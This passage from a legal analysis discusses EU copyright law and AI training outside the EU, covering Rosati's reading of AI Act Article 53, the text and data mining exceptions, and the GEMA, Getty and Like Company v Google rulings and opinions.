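The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler observes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these "simple" requests were less simple than their title suggested. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the AI Office has found a provider in breach of the rules.

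Providers of newer models must already publish summaries of their training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines the quality of such summaries. When providers of older models publish theirs, they may leave gaps if they explain that the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

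The European Parliament wants to go further, and on 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to Brussels Signal (2026), Parliament insists that generative AI must operate within EU copyright law wherever training takes place. It also proposes a central register of opted-out works, managed by the EU Intellectual Property Office. Baker Botts' *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright* notes the underlying complaint that opt-outs are often impractical and may not cover every relevant act of mining.

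Parliament's position on foreign training is close to Rosati's, but it adds little to her legal case because the resolution has no immediate legal effect. In *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), Communia, a group that campaigns for the public domain, calls the resolution incoherent and objects especially to its provisions on press publishers.

The Commission is considering whether to change copyright law. The DSM Directive provides for a review no earlier than June 2026. That month, Euroconsumers (2026) responded to a call for evidence for a copyright impact assessment, arguing against restrictive changes to the present balance. If the review leads to legislation, the EU could put a rule on training outside the EU in a binding article, and Quintais's objection to relying on recital 106 would no longer apply.

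## Court cases that test Rosati's reading, 2025 to 2026

While the Commission considers whether to change the law, courts have begun to decide what the existing copyright rules require of AI developers. Their decisions affect how heavily Rosati's reading would burden a provider. If a copyright policy must treat copying in Virginia as though EU law governed it, the burden depends on how much of that copying EU law permits. Rosati thinks it permits rather little, and she explained why in a post for The IPKat on 13 October 2025.

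### How far the mining exceptions go

Some commentators argue that training falls outside copyright, because the copies are only intermediate or because a model takes only unprotected ideas from a work. Rosati rejects both arguments, because even a copy that exists for a few seconds during training is a reproduction. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue instead that training is not, as such, an act of reproduction.

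Rosati then repeats her view that the TDM exceptions cover only part of AI development. This is surely right about a chatbot's answers, which are not produced for the purpose of mining. The case of training is less clear, because a model's weights are arguably the kind of information that TDM is meant to generate. Rosati's post does not specify which copies made during training would fall outside TDM.

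Her second argument uses the three-step test, a treaty rule that limits all copyright exceptions. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and must not unreasonably harm rightholders. Rosati argues that an exception for all AI development would be too broad to count as a special case. It would probably fail the second step too, because a World Trade Organization panel has held that normal exploitation includes markets that are only emerging, and rightholders have begun to sell training licences. On the third step, she argues that the harm includes losing control over a work, so a right to payment without a right to refuse might not be enough.

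To Rosati, a tool that helps doctors with diagnoses seems a different case from a service whose songs compete with songs made by people.

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, had defended the exceptions on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog twelve days earlier. Rosati counts him among the commentators who think the exceptions could fully cover unlicensed AI development. He warned against using the three-step test as a "backdoor" for declaring the exceptions inapplicable to generative AI. Rosati replies that international law already subjects every exception to the test, so it is not an additional rule.

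That reply shows that the test applies, but not that training fails it. The opt-out is a difficulty for Rosati here, because a record company that wants to sell training licences can take its catalogue out of the Article 4 exception. The exception does less damage to rightholders' market if they can opt out, although opting out works much better for a record company than for a photographer whose pictures are all over the web.

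Rosati concludes that developers should buy licences. She cites OpenAI's agreements with Axel Springer and the Financial Times, a music service that ElevenLabs launched with the rights groups Merlin and Kobalt, and new collective licences from bodies that represent many rightholders. She also quotes the American judge in *Kadrey v Meta*, who wrote that it would be "ridiculous" to suppose that AI companies could not find a way to pay. But Meta won that case because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market.

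Other copyright scholars see dangers in licensing. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written for the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy". Non-European multinationals would then sell AI as a service, while authors' consent and their fair share of the revenue would remain unresolved.

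If Rosati is right, a provider could honour every opt-out and still have an inadequate policy under Article 53, because the policy would also need to provide for licences where no copyright exception applies.

### Does a trained model contain copies?

Rosati's comparison between AI models and pirated records depends on whether a work remains in the finished model. Two courts reached opposite conclusions on this within a week of each other in November 2025.

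The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI, claiming that its models had memorised song lyrics by nine German authors and reproduced them without permission (Aera, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, 2026). The Munich Regional Court agreed on 11 November. It treated the memorised lyrics as copies within the model itself, separate from the copies in the chatbot's answers, and held that the TDM exception covered neither.

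The High Court of England and Wales ruled on *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs to train an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an unlawful import. UK law treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The court found that the model did not store Getty's photographs and so was not an infringing copy. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, such a model is not an infringing copy even if its training involved infringing acts abroad.

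The British import rule is close to what Rosati wants from EU law, since it requires a judge to treat production abroad as if it had taken place in the UK. Getty relied on that rule and still lost. The English judgment does not bind EU courts, but it suggests that an import argument can succeed against a model only if the model contains the work.

The two rulings may be easier to reconcile than they look, because each court may have been right about the model it considered. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so a language model can easily memorize them, whereas an image generator is trained on most photographs only a few times.

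The Munich approach matters for models trained abroad because it gives a claimant a local act to sue over. If a provider trains a model in Virginia and installs it on a server in Frankfurt, and the weights contain a song, the installation copies that song in Germany. German law governs that copy under ordinary territorial rules, so the songwriter does not need recital 106 or Rosati's functional argument.

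But this route is much narrower than Rosati's. It helps only people whose works the model has memorised, probably a small share of those whose works it was trained on. It also fails if the provider keeps the weights in Virginia and sends only answers to Germany. Both decisions came from courts of first instance, and memorisation is hard to prove or exclude. At a Court of Justice hearing in March 2026, Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule out memorisation, as Hong reported for Courthouse News, but said there was no evidence that Google's model had reproduced the articles in dispute.

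### Anne Frank and the place of an output

If a model's weights stay abroad, a claimant must rely on the model's answers, and a case about an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts could make such claims easier. Parts of the manuscripts are still in copyright in the Netherlands but not in some other countries. The edition's website blocks visitors from the Netherlands, but they can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises their location. The Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether putting a work online can count as communicating it to the public in a country that the publisher did not target.

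Advocate General Rantos answered yes in January 2026, which amounts to a test of accessibility. In *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, Rosati (2026) found the answer intriguing because it went against the trend towards targeting. Advocate General Szpunar had already taken a similar view in *Grand Production*, a dispute about streaming television broadcasts that ended without a judgment.

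If the judges followed Rantos, rightholders would no longer need to prove targeting through evidence such as a website's language, advertising or delivery arrangements. They would also have more choice about where to sue, which can matter a good deal because some national courts routinely grant injunctions that cover several countries and others never do. However, under the Court's earlier decisions on jurisdiction, a claimant who sues in a country merely because the content is accessible there can recover only the damage suffered in that country.

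Rosati argues that accessibility could also give "(fuller) effect" to Article 53(1)(c). She now expressly counts the generation of outputs among the steps that must comply with EU law. If a model reproduces its training data in recognisable form, it does not matter where the provider trained it or keeps its servers. The rightholder could sue wherever the output is accessible, but would still have to prove that the output derived from the protected work and establish whether the provider or the user was responsible.

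In the post, Rosati calls it "incorrect" to regard Article 53(1)(c) as an attempt to apply EU law extraterritorially. She does not repeat her 2024 concessions about sovereignty and territoriality, but she also offers no new authority on training copies. Quintais disagrees just as firmly. He said of applying EU rules to training abroad, "That's simply not how copyright law works," in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

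The accessibility test does not resolve their disagreement. It can place an output in France because a reader in Lyon can see it, but it cannot place a training copy there if the copy is on a server in Virginia that nobody in France can access.

Even for outputs, the accessibility test would probably change little for the companies Article 53 covers, because a company that sells subscriptions to French customers would usually meet a targeting test anyway. The accessibility test would help more against a foreign service that does no business in the EU, but such a service may not owe the Article 53 duties. Rosati was also writing before the judges had ruled.

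### Szpunar on training and the exception

Szpunar returned to these questions in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites and claims that Google's Gemini chatbot infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the separate right that the DSM Directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. The company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

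Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concern training. In his Opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advises the judges not to answer them. He cites the lack of evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He also reasons that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right does not cover it.

The Advocate General nevertheless gives a view for completeness. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his view is that the text and data mining exception allows developers, as a general rule, to train language models on protected works without permission.

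The exception still has conditions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books). Rightholders can also opt out. Google, as quoted in AFP's *IA* (2026), responded that Szpunar had recognised that EU law authorises training on publicly accessible information. This is correct but incomplete, because a publicly accessible article can still carry a valid opt-out.

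Szpunar agrees with Rosati that training involves acts of reproduction, which Bonadio and Guadamuz dispute. His view of lawful access also seems somewhat closer to hers than the code of practice is, since a source can be obviously illegal before any court has ruled against it.

Szpunar disagrees with Rosati about the exception itself. He concludes that the three-step test does not call for a narrower reading, because training is a special case that neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rightholders. He still accepts some of the facts that Rosati relies on. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the Opinion's statements about the market, including that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also thinks that individual licences would be costly to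 arrange, and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such. The point about competition weakens Rosati's example of AI songs that compete with human ones.

If the Court adopts this view, Rosati's reading of Article 53 would burden foreign providers less. The Tokyo company in the earlier example would still need a licence for the German newspaper's archive, but generally not for lawfully accessible works whose owners had not reserved their rights. Rosati could therefore be right about where EU standards apply but wrong about how strict they are.

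The Opinion is also relevant to whether licensing is as practicable as Rosati hopes. Szpunar believes publishers would be in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel doubts this, because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose search traffic, while a chatbot that loses one publisher's articles can use another's. This criticism concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, but it would also apply to training licences if refusing one put a publisher's search ranking at risk.

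### Chatbot answers and training abroad

Szpunar wants the Court to concentrate on the chatbot's answers. In his view, an answer based on a retrieved article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or another technical barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's wording and form so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A provider that keeps its commitment under the code to install safeguards on outputs would already have gone some way towards taking such measures.

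Like Company's own example looks weak under this test. Gemini summarised an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the summary does not appear to infringe.

Szpunar also finds that applying the press publishers' right to the chatbot is consistent with territoriality. This supports Rosati's view on outputs, which was already fairly close to Quintais's.

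They disagree about training abroad. Preiss (2026), in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*, reports that the Court asked whether Google's foreign training escapes copyright rules. Szpunar devotes a separate part of his Opinion to whether EU copyright and related rights can protect works against training outside the EU, but the press release does not include his answer.

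Either answer would have limited significance, because the question belongs to the part of the case that Szpunar considers hypothetical, and he warns that some of his views there are provisional. The answer would also concern property rights, and the Opinion's account of the relevant law covers two copyright directives and Hungarian law but not the AI Act. The regulatory reading of Article 53 could still stand even if EU copyright cannot apply to training abroad. A ruling that it can would support Rosati's broadest claim, that EU law may govern the copies themselves, for which *Mircom* provided little support.

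AFP expects the judgment within about six months of the Opinion and notes that the Court usually follows its Advocates General. If it does so here, it will rule on chatbot answers and decline to answer the questions about training. The Court would then not decide whether EU copyright law applies to a model trained in Virginia or Tokyo until a case in which the claimant can show that the provider used her work.
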